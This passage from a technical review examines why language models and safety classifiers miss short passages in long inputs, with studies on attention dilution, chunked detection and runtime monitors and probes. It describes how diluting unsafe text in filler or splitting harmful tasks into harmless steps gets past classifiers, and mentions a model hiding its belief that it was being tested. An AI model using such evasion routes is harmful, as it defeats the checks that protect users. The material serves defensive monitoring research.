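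The extra pass adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token. Because most of the computation goes into reading the input, Ye and colleagues estimate that the total increases by about 4–6% when a model writes 8,000 tokens from a 128,000-token input.

DySCO would help with the ibuprofen question only if the retrieval heads already gave the disclosure some attention. DySCO uses heads identified on factual questions, and none of its tests involved a warning that the user doesn't mention. If the heads attended to the tax form instead, DySCO would strengthen that attention. It could also make a refusal cliff worse by giving more weight to the text that the suppression heads attend to.

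### Why a head attends where it does

Patching can show that a head stopped attending to the disclosure, but not why. Attribution graphs are meant to explain the individual steps of a model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a version that replaces part of each layer with a more interpretable component. This component represents its input with features that each respond to something recognisable, such as names or medicines. The graph's links measure how strongly one feature affects another or the output.

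These graphs usually keep the attention weights fixed, so they can trace information through a head but can't show why the head attended there, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains in a study of image generators. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that end at a probe's concept instead of an output token. Such graphs could help an investigator trace what activates a kidney probe, but they also hold attention fixed.

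Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score itself. The query and the key are both computed from the residual stream, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{m}\sum_{n} x_m\, y_n \; u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_n$$

Here $x_m$ is the strength of a feature at the current position $i$, and $y_n$ is the strength of a feature at the earlier position $j$. Their directions are $u_m$ and $u_n$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key transformations. The full sum also includes constant terms and an error term for what the features don't capture.

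In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" after a sentence about Aunt Sally. The heads that retrieved "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped the heads from matching the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally", the model predicted common aunt names instead.

In the kidney conversation, this method could distinguish dilution from a poor query. Suppose a head attends to the disclosure in the short run but not in the long one. The features at the disclosure are the same in both runs, so if the disclosure's attention score is lower in the long run, the cause must be a different query or the effect of distance on position encodings. If the score is unchanged and only the attention weight is lower, more of the attention must be going to other tokens.

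Finding the responsible tokens is harder. Kamath and colleagues say that their method explains the scores but not the competition between positions, and that they still have to look for important inhibiting effects by hand. Searching by hand is manageable in their examples of a few sentences, but a head at the end of the kidney conversation can attend to 80,000 positions.

The graphs also become very large. According to *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), the resources needed to build one grow in proportion to input length. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allows 360 active features per token, which would add up to about 29 million in an 80,000-token conversation. It describes evaluating graphs for 100 prompts as substantial work.

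Training the model to attend to fewer tokens can simplify the graphs. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a version of GPT-2 trained this way needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. But the additional training changes the model, so the new version may lose the disclosure for a different reason than the original, or not lose it at all.

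Patching first is more practical for a long conversation. Once it has narrowed the search to a few heads, the investigator can split those heads' attention scores at the decision point for only the disclosure and the tokens that received the most attention. Tools for this are starting to appear. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention and list the pairs of features behind it.

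## A full trace in safety classifiers reading long inputs

Safety classifiers make a good test case because their decision point is easy to find. Their instructions always ask whether the text is unsafe, and most answer with a single word. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues traced missed detections in long inputs from the verdict back to attention, then changed the attention to see whether detection recovered.

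### Diluting a passage and repeating it

The test passages were short prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe in 17 existing safety benchmarks. The researchers placed each passage in Wikipedia text at one of five positions, from the beginning to the end. The inputs had eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They had first run the Wikipedia text through a set of classifiers and discarded every piece that any of them flagged, so the correct verdict depended only on the passage.

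The researchers tested 13 open classifiers. Two of these have a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and the researchers scored each under both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations in all.

As an input gets longer, an unsafe passage in it makes up a smaller share of the text. To separate the effects of length and dilution, the researchers built a control that fills the entire input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the input can grow without diluting the unsafe content.

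Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that a classifier labels unsafe. Averaged over the 13 classifiers, using the strict setting for those with two settings, it fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words with dilution. In the control, which had no dilution, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. The drop was 50.9 points with dilution and 17.9 without it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause.

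The control may understate the harm from length because a classifier that misses one copy of the passage can still catch another. Some copies are also always at the beginning and end, where the classifiers did best in the main test. For unsafe prompts in 16,384-word inputs, recall was 30.9 points higher at the two ends than at the three positions between them. The passage takes up the same share of the input wherever it is, so its share alone can't explain that gap.

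The table shows how much the classifiers differed. Safe recall is the share of safe inputs that a classifier labels safe.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% |
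| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 settings, and by 1.3 points on average across all 15. Most classifiers moved towards labelling everything safe, and ShieldGemma eventually did. WildGuard also failed to follow the required format in 39.7% of its outputs at the greatest length, and the researchers counted these outputs as wrong whichever label was correct.

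In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found similar losses when they blended harmful material with longer harmless text. The detection rates of four safeguards fell by at least 0.25.

The results in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) fit dilution less well. Adding retrieved Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful questions changed the verdicts of five classifiers in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. But a single document caused most of this effect, and for most of the classifiers ten documents were little worse than one. If dilution were the main cause, the other nine should have mattered more. However, these inputs were far shorter than the longest in *LongGuard*, and the template that joined the documents to the question may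 have helped the classifiers find the question.

The two studies' findings on related text also conflict, though both effects are small. When judging responses, four of the five classifiers that She and colleagues tested changed their verdicts more often with relevant documents than with random ones. In *LongGuard*, filler on the same topic as the passage raised unsafe recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that this filler keeps the classifier's representation of risk active.

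### From attention to the verdict

For the internal analysis, the researchers chose six classifiers whose heads can attend to the whole input. They measured attention from the last token, where the classifier computes the logits for its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. They then calculated how much went to the unsafe passage, the Wikipedia text, and the template, which includes the classifier's instructions.

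As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention mass on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the classifier. Most of the lost attention went to the growing Wikipedia text. In the control, the unsafe text received more attention at the longest length than at the shortest.

The longest inputs have 128 times as many words as the shortest. If every token had the same score, the attention on a passage of fixed size would fall by a factor of up to 128. It actually fell much less, so the heads must have continued to give the passage higher scores than the filler.

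The next step is the margin, which is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". A positive margin gives an unsafe verdict. The average margin on unsafe inputs shrank in all six classifiers as the inputs got longer, and in several classifiers the margin fell below zero for many inputs. The margins showed no general decline in the control.

Chen and colleagues say the control showed no dilution and no drop in margin or recall. The claim about recall can be true of these six classifiers at most, because average recall across all 13 fell by 17.9 points in the control.

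### What the correlations can establish

Attention, margin and recall could all decline with length without one causing another. To test for this, the researchers took the average of each measure for every classifier at every length, which gives 48 data points, and calculated partial correlations. For two measures $x$ and $y$ and a third variable $z$, here the logarithm of length, the partial correlation is

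$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

It shows how closely $x$ and $y$ still vary together once a straight-line effect of $z$ has gone from both.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The three measures are therefore related by more than their shared decline with length. The correlations are also consistent with attention affecting recall only through the margin. Applying the formula again to hold the margin constant as well as length reduces the correlation between attention and recall from 0.56 to about 0.05.

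But this last result would be likely even if attention caused nothing. The sign of the margin decides the verdict, so almost anything that correlates with recall will seem to act through the margin. Controlling for length also doesn't remove the differences between classifiers. For example, better training could separately increase a classifier's attention on unsafe text, its margins and its recall. The 48 points aren't independent either, since each classifier supplies eight of them and three of the six classifiers come from the same Llama model.

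*On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* points out that data can fit a mediation hypothesis without proving it, because the link from the mediator to the outcome is still a correlation. Chen and colleagues accept this and call their result "mediation consistency". Testing for causation requires intervening on the attention itself.

### The heads that favour unsafe text

To decide which heads to change, the researchers compared how much attention each head gives to a token in the unsafe passage and to a token in the filler. For head $h$, with attention masses $A^h_{\text{passage}}$ and $A^h_{\text{filler}}$ on stretches of $n_{\text{passage}}$ and $n_{\text{filler}}$ tokens, the ratio is

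$$\sigma_h = \frac{A^h_{\text{passage}} / n_{\text{passage}}}{A^h_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

If a head puts 5% of its attention on a 100-token passage and 60% on 30,000 tokens of filler, each passage token gets 0.05% and each filler token 0.002%, a ratio of 25. A head that spreads its attention evenly across all tokens has a ratio of 1. The researchers ranked the heads by this ratio at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks, and selected the top 5%, which is about 51 heads in a model with 1,024. Most of the selected heads were between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

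The researchers then ran the same inputs through the general-purpose base models the classifiers were trained from. Classifier heads that attended strongly to unsafe passages tended to do so in the base models too, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,768 words. But the classifiers' top heads put 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention on those passages as the base models' top heads did. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthened existing retrieval heads rather than creating new routes.

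The very top of the rankings changed more than this suggests. The leading heads of a classifier and those of its base model overlapped by 9% to 47%, so in some classifiers, training seems to have promoted heads that were much less prominent in the base model.

### Two interventions with different gains

The first intervention changed which text the classifiers could attend to in inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. The six classifiers detected 47.8% of the unsafe inputs when everything was visible and 70.2% when only the unsafe passage and the template were visible. When the researchers left an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible in place of the passage, the classifiers detected 24.0%, so shortening the input alone did not restore detection.

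The 24.0% also shows that some apparent detections were false alarms, because the classifiers had no access to unsafe content in that condition. The 47.8% baseline is hard to reconcile with the study's main results, in which the same six classifiers averaged about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

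In the second intervention, the researchers left all the text visible and multiplied the attention from the decision token to the unsafe passage, but only in the selected heads. They then rescaled each head's weights to sum to one. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is good evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the verdict.

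The effect is still small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler, even though the largest boost was strong. At 32,768 words, LlamaGuard3's top heads gave the passage 9.4% of their attention on average, and multiplying by 8 would raise a head at that level to about 45%.

Hiding the filler affects every head and stops filler tokens from passing signals to the decision token by the relay path, including any that push the decision towards "safe". The boost affects only 5% of the heads, and only at the last token. The difference between the two gains suggests that much of the failure occurs outside the direct path through these heads.

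Dividing 6.4 by 22.4 does not give the share of the failure that the heads explain (29%), because the gains were still growing at the largest multiplier. The selection may also have missed important heads, because the ratio $\sigma_h$ measures only where a head attends, not what it writes. Gema and colleagues found that heads chosen for what they write can matter more than heads chosen for copying.

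### Splitting the input into chunks

The boost can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing where the unsafe passage is. Chunked detection avoids this problem by splitting the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, running the classifier on each one, and labeling the whole input unsafe if the classifier flags any segment. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 39% of a 256-word segment.

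Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier that detects prompts meant to subvert a model, can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer prompts and scanning the segments in parallel. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies a similar idea within a probe, using the highest token score instead of a weighted average so that harmless text can't dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

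The any-chunk rule also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a safe chunk with probability $p$, and errors on different chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $N$ chunks is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ = 1%, a safe document of 64 chunks has a 47% chance of a false alarm, and one of 256 chunks has a 92% chance. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for a 64-chunk document, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one safe chunk in 1,250.

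The table shows the average false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured in six classifiers, with the number of chunks in brackets.

| Input length | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% (16) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 16,384 words | 64.2% (256) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

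These rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts from the single-chunk rate. With $p$ = 14.2%, two independent chunks would give a rate of 26%, but the measured rate was 16.6%. This is probably because the extra chunks contain only Wikipedia text that had already passed several classifiers, while the safe passages come from benchmarks, some of which include harmless requests that look harmful. Ordinary emails or forum posts would not have been screened this way, so false alarms could rise faster in real use.

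Other ways of combining the segments may help. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) identifies how the segments of a text relate to one another, for example when one elaborates on another, and uses these relations to combine their safety scores. The paper reports better detection in long texts and significantly fewer false alarms.

### Sharpening the selected heads

The second repair, attention-head sharpening, leaves the input whole. In the selected heads, it divides every attention score by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between scores. If each token in a 100-token passage scores 3 points above each of 30,000 filler tokens, the passage gets about 6% of the head's attention. With $\tau$ = 0.5, the gap doubles to 6 points and the passage's share rises to 57%.

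Unlike the boost, sharpening can be used without knowing where the passage is. Like scaling scores with input length, it helps only if the head already scores the passage above the other text. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, while chunking works with any classifier.

Both repairs run the ordinary classifier first and keep any unsafe verdict. If the verdict is safe, they apply a setting chosen in advance based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The table shows averages across the six classifiers. F1 has a maximum of 100 and combines recall with precision, which is the share of unsafe verdicts that are correct. The other two test sets are model responses that the researchers lengthened with Wikipedia text.

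| Measure | No repair | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, main test | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False alarms, main test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| False alarms, lengthened Qwen3Guard responses | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| False alarms, lengthened ReasoningShield responses | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Tokens processed, 256-word input | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, 32,768-word input | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

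Across five test sets, chunking raised the main score by 21.8 points on average and sharpening raised it by 12.6. The gains varied widely between classifiers. Chunking added 40.0 points for NemotronGuardV3 and nothing for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Adjusting the settings to the input added little, since a single chunk size for each classifier gave 20.4 of the 21.8 points.

Chunking raised detection from 73.6% to 100% on a test set of attacks that show the model many examples of harmful exchanges before making a harmful request. This test set favors chunking because harmful text runs through the whole prompt, so the classifier could detect the attack in many different chunks. The set also contains no safe inputs, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

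False alarms matter more in deployment than in these tests. Over 40% of the main test's inputs were safe, but if 999 of every 1,000 long documents in deployment are safe, a false-alarm rate of 29.4% means about 294 false alarms for each unsafe document.

### Harm that no single passage contains

All the long inputs are artificial, and the researchers made most of them by inserting a passage into unrelated text. When they repeated the test with real chat conversations, computer code and Chinese text as filler, recall fell by 41.3, 34.7 and 33.0 points between the shortest and longest inputs, so the decline is not specific to English Wikipedia. But an inserted passage still differs from a threat that develops naturally over a conversation. The classifiers were all open models, so the results may not apply to the private ones that some companies use.

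A more basic limit is that each unsafe passage is harmful on its own. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks into steps that look harmless individually. Four classifiers flagged at most 4.1% of the first steps, but between 15.3% and 27.0% of the tasks when they read all the steps together. The longer input improved detection because it contained more of the evidence, although the classifiers still missed most of the harmful tasks.

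*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each page in a task is harmless alone, but the combination is dangerous. In one task, a client's record says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another page describes a hot-tub session at 40 °C, and the user asks the agent to book it for her. A model couldn't tell the dangerous tasks from safe versions of them when it saw either page alone, but it nearly always could when it saw all the pages.

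Chunked detection would therefore approve both pages and the booking. It would also approve the kidney conversation, where the disclosure and the ibuprofen question are each harmless on their own and about 80,000 tokens apart.

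## Whether the failure can be detected at runtime

A runtime monitor checks a deployed model while it reads its input or writes its reply, and can raise an alarm before anyone acts on the output. Most monitors look for something harmful in a single place, so, like chunked detection, they would not flag the kidney conversation. A monitor for propagation failures has to establish that the model registered the disclosure when reading it, and that the disclosure is missing from the decision or has no effect on it.

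### A rule with two thresholds

Suppose a probe for kidney disease reads every token of the earlier messages, and $e$ is its highest score. Another probe looks for the same feature at the decision point and gives a score $d$. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$e \ge \tau_e \quad \text{and} \quad d < \tau_d$$

The table applies this rule to six versions of the conversation, with invented scores and with thresholds of $\tau_e = 0.9$ and $\tau_d = 0.3$.

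| Conversation | $e$ | $d$ | Reply | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure not read at the decision point | 0.97 | 0.08 | Dose | Yes, correct |
| Disclosure read and used | 0.97 | 0.81 | Warning | No, correct |
| Disclosure read but outweighed | 0.97 | 0.74 | Dose | No, a miss |
| "My eGFR came back at 22", never understood | 0.12 | 0.05 | Dose | No, a miss |
| Disclosure, then a question about the tax form | 0.97 | 0.06 | Tax advice | Yes, false |
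| No illness, but a recipe for steak and kidney pie | 0.93 | 0.04 | Dose | Yes, false |

To catch the case where other signals outweigh the disclosure, the monitor has to measure the disclosure's effect on the decision rather than its presence. It could block the decision point's attention to the first message and check whether the logits change. This requires recomputing only one token, but information from the disclosure can still reach the decision point through the tokens in between. Deleting the disclosure blocks both the direct and indirect routes, but the model then has to reprocess the 80,000 tokens that follow.

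The simplest way to measure the disclosure's effect is to look at the output. If the warning has a probability of 12% at the decision point, that probability can replace $d$, and it falls below the threshold whether the disclosure was outweighed or never reached that point. Someone then has to specify in advance what an acceptable reply looks like, which is easy for some prohibitions. For example, a program can compare the recipient's address in a tool call with the company's domain without access to the model's internals.

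Neither threshold helps when the model never understood the disclosure, because there is no early reading to compare. A stronger model reading the first message might still detect the disclosure.

The false alarm over the tax form has a different cause. Kidney disease has no bearing on tax, so the reading should be low even when the model is working correctly. The monitor must therefore check only decisions that the disclosure could affect, such as replies that recommend a medicine. This requires either another detector or a list of the decisions relevant to each feature.

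Choosing where to measure $d$ is harder when the model reasons before answering. A monitor that takes the highest reading anywhere in the reasoning will miss failures like the one Yin and colleagues found, where the refusal signal lasted through the reasoning and dropped sharply in the final few tokens. A monitor that reads only the last token may raise a false alarm when the model has already used the disclosure to rule out ibuprofen and no longer represents the illness itself.

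### Acting on the early reading alone

A simpler monitor, which does not use $d$, intervenes whenever the early probe has fired and the user asks about a medicine. It could, for example, repeat the disclosure next to the question.

Suppose 1,000 conversations contain both the disclosure and a question about painkillers, and the model overlooks the disclosure in 100 of them. The simple monitor acts 1,000 times, 900 of them unnecessarily. Suppose the second reading catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 successes. The two-reading monitor then acts only 135 times, but misses 10 failures. If an unnecessary action costs $c$ and a missed failure costs $M$, the two-reading monitor is cheaper when

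$$45c + 10M < 900c$$

which means $M < 85.5c$. Repeating one sentence costs almost nothing, and kidney damage costs far more than 86 times as much, so for reminders the early reading alone is better. The balance can shift if each alarm goes to a nurse for a ten-minute review. Acting on the early reading would then take 150 hours of unnecessary reviews, against 7.5 hours with the comparison.

The comparison adds little if the model nearly always fails, because it would prevent few false alarms. It adds nothing if the early text is a reason to act whatever the model does with it, as when a safety classifier has to flag dangerous instructions hidden in a document.

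A monitor could also combine the two approaches by adding a reminder in response to the early reading, then using the second reading to check whether the reminder worked. The check is useful because Zhu and Yuan found that restating a rule doesn't always restore compliance.

### Probes that work on long inputs

The early reading depends on a probe that can find a short passage in a very long input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, shows that ordinary designs do this badly. The probes use one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the long tests, the researchers surrounded a request with computer code, making inputs of up to about a million tokens.

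The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 20-token request in a 900,000-token input contributes only 0.002% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but it uses a softmax like the one in an attention head, so long inputs dilute the request there too. Training on short inputs does not require the probe to learn to give the request an attention score far enough above the other tokens' scores to stand out in a long input.

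Taking the highest-scoring token instead of an average removes the dilution, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. The rolling-mean design is a compromise. At each position $t$, it averages the token scores $v_j$ over a window of ten tokens, using learned weights $\alpha_j$:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The probe then takes the highest of these averages. The weights are relative to the window, so text outside it can't dilute them. Averaging also gives a single odd token less influence than it would have under a plain maximum. Every probe in the table except the last was trained only on short inputs.

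| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

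AlphaEvolve is a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, and here it started from an attention probe. Its design came within 0.15 points of the probe trained on long inputs, without the 22-fold increase in training cost. That increase arose because the activations for long inputs do not fit in the processors' memory. The difference between the AlphaEvolve and rolling-mean designs could easily be chance. The paper's text says that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but its results show that they raise too few.

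The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when many attacks are missed. The rolling-mean probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same inputs, missed 14% and 21%.

The result for multi-turn attacks matters most for the kidney conversation. A ten-token window can't hold both the disclosure and the question, so a single probe of this kind would work only if the activations at the question already contained information from the disclosure, which they may not when propagation fails. The design is better suited to the early reading, where the whole disclosure fits into one or two windows.

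### Monitors that read attention

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads attention weights instead of activations. The monitor treats the text as a graph whose nodes are tokens, and each link carries the attention weights between two tokens in every layer and head. A small neural network passes information along these links and gives a risk score after each token.

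The monitor is meant to work on models it was not trained on, which is difficult because heads with the same number function differently in different models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but when an attention measure was compared between heads in the same position on one invented word, the correlation was only 0.04. LEMON therefore treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable.

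The researchers trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect sorting 100. For detecting unsupported statements in answers based on supplied documents, LEMON averaged 69.4, compared with 59.8 for a method that uses the model's own token probabilities. A version of LEMON with these probabilities but no attention weights scored 64.5, so attention added about 5 points.

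LEMON averaged an AUC of 65.0 when predicting from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. If the scores for successful and failed attacks followed bell curves of the same width, it would catch only about 4% of successful attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

One of the baselines is close to a monitor for propagation failures. It measures how much the last token of the prompt attends to the instructions, averaged over all heads and layers, and predicts failure when that attention is low. Its average AUC was 58.5, and in two of the six models it did worse than chance. Averaging over every head may explain the poor results, since only a few heads retrieve distant text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test a version restricted to retrieval heads.

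LEMON adds 6–8% to the time Llama 2 13B takes to generate each token, measured on one example. In the faster of its two versions, the monitor's own network accounts for only 0.3 of the additional 2.6 milliseconds. Most of the rest is spent extracting the attention weights from the model and adding each new token and its links to the monitor's map of the text. The fast attention programs that most systems use process the text in blocks, keep running totals and discard the individual weights. LEMON needs those weights, so it has to use a slower program that stores them.

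The measured overhead is for generating text. Processing a long input this way would add much more, because each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads has about 3.2 billion attention weights in an 80,000-token conversation. A monitor for the ibuprofen question needs only the weights of 20 retrieval heads at the decision point, about 1.6 million in total. The software could recompute those from the cached keys while the model keeps using the fast program.

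### Predicting failure before the reply

Another approach skips the comparison and trains a probe to predict whether the reply will be wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did this for maths and programming problems, with probes on the last few tokens of the prompt. On maths, the probe's AUC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78 when the model reasoned briefly to 64 when it reasoned at length, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

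The decline makes sense if long reasoning settles outcomes that were still open when the prompt ended. But a more complex probe reached 76 with long reasoning, so some of the information was probably present in a form a linear probe could not detect. The complex probe is not a dependable fix, though, because it did slightly worse than the linear one with medium reasoning.

These probes may also be detecting how hard a question is. A model usually fails a maths problem because the problem is hard, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached an AUC of 58 to 68. Detecting difficulty would not help with the kidney conversation, because the ibuprofen question is easy. A probe for this failure would need training on long conversations in which the same model sometimes uses the disclosure and sometimes does not.

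Unlike the two-reading rule, a probe trained that way could detect a disclosure that was outweighed as well as one that was never read. But it would not identify what the model had overlooked, so the software could not choose which passage to repeat. The software could still send the conversation to a stronger model, much as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used its probes to choose a model for each problem, which cut costs on one maths benchmark by up to 70%.

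### Spending more computation on unclear cases

Most conversations contain no failure, so running an expensive check on all of them is wasteful. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed a probe that does more work only when the answer is unclear. It starts as an ordinary linear probe on an activation vector $z$, then adds terms that depend on combinations of activations:

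$$s_n = w_0 + w_1 \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

After each value of $k$, the monitor converts the score into a probability. It stops if the result is clear, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise computes the next term. In some models, the additional terms raised accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompt by up to 10% over a linear probe. Stopping early gave about the same accuracy as computing every term, and took little more computation than the linear probe.

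In a long conversation, however, this probe would probably stop too soon. Oldfield and colleagues compute $z$ by averaging the activations over all the prompt's tokens, so a 12-token disclosure of kidney disease would make up only 0.015% of the average in an 80,000-token prompt. The disclosure would barely affect the linear stage, which would return a confident "no", and the probe would never compute the later terms. Computing $z$ over short windows, as the rolling-mean probe does, could avoid this.

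The Gemini researchers applied the same principle, using a second model as the expensive stage. Their probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the inputs whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every input.

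### Features that nobody listed in advance

A probe trained to detect mentions of kidney disease won't help when a user mentions a penicillin allergy. Someone has to list the disclosures that matter and collect training examples for each, and operators can add new rules at any time.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many artificial training conversations different probes need. A probe for high-stakes situations made half of its eventual improvement after a median of 22 examples, while a probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 164.

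The instruction probe needed more examples because training on one kind of failure helps it little with another. The test set includes unjustified refusals, replies that drift away from a supplied document and replies that contradict one. On real data, a probe trained on one kind of instruction failure had an AUC of only 59 on the others, compared with 87 for high-stakes situations. Within a single kind, about 11 artificial examples were enough for half of the improvement. A probe for overlooked kidney disease might therefore need few training examples, but the same probe might miss an overlooked pregnancy. Checkervarty cut every conversation off at 1,024 tokens, so the study doesn't show how the number of examples needed changes with distance.

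Adding probes also adds false alarms, just as splitting an input into more chunks does.

Methods that put a model's activations into words could avoid the need for a list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. A description gets a high reward if the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so it has to contain much of what the vector represents.

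The descriptions revealed user traits that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. An illness might show up the same way. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

To apply the two-reading rule, a monitor could save the description from the end of the first message and compare it with one written at the decision point. If only the early description mentioned kidney disease, that would be a reason to raise an alarm. The evidence would be weak, though, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and a short text can leave out things that the vector contains. This method would also take much more compute than a probe, since a full-sized model has to write each description.

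Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Developers can currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

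An alternative to written descriptions takes less compute. It applies a single linear transformation at each intermediate layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they caution that the result is preliminary.

### False alarms when failures are rare

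Suppose the model overlooks a relevant disclosure in one conversation out of every 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations with a failure, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In 100,000 conversations there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 conversations without a failure, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

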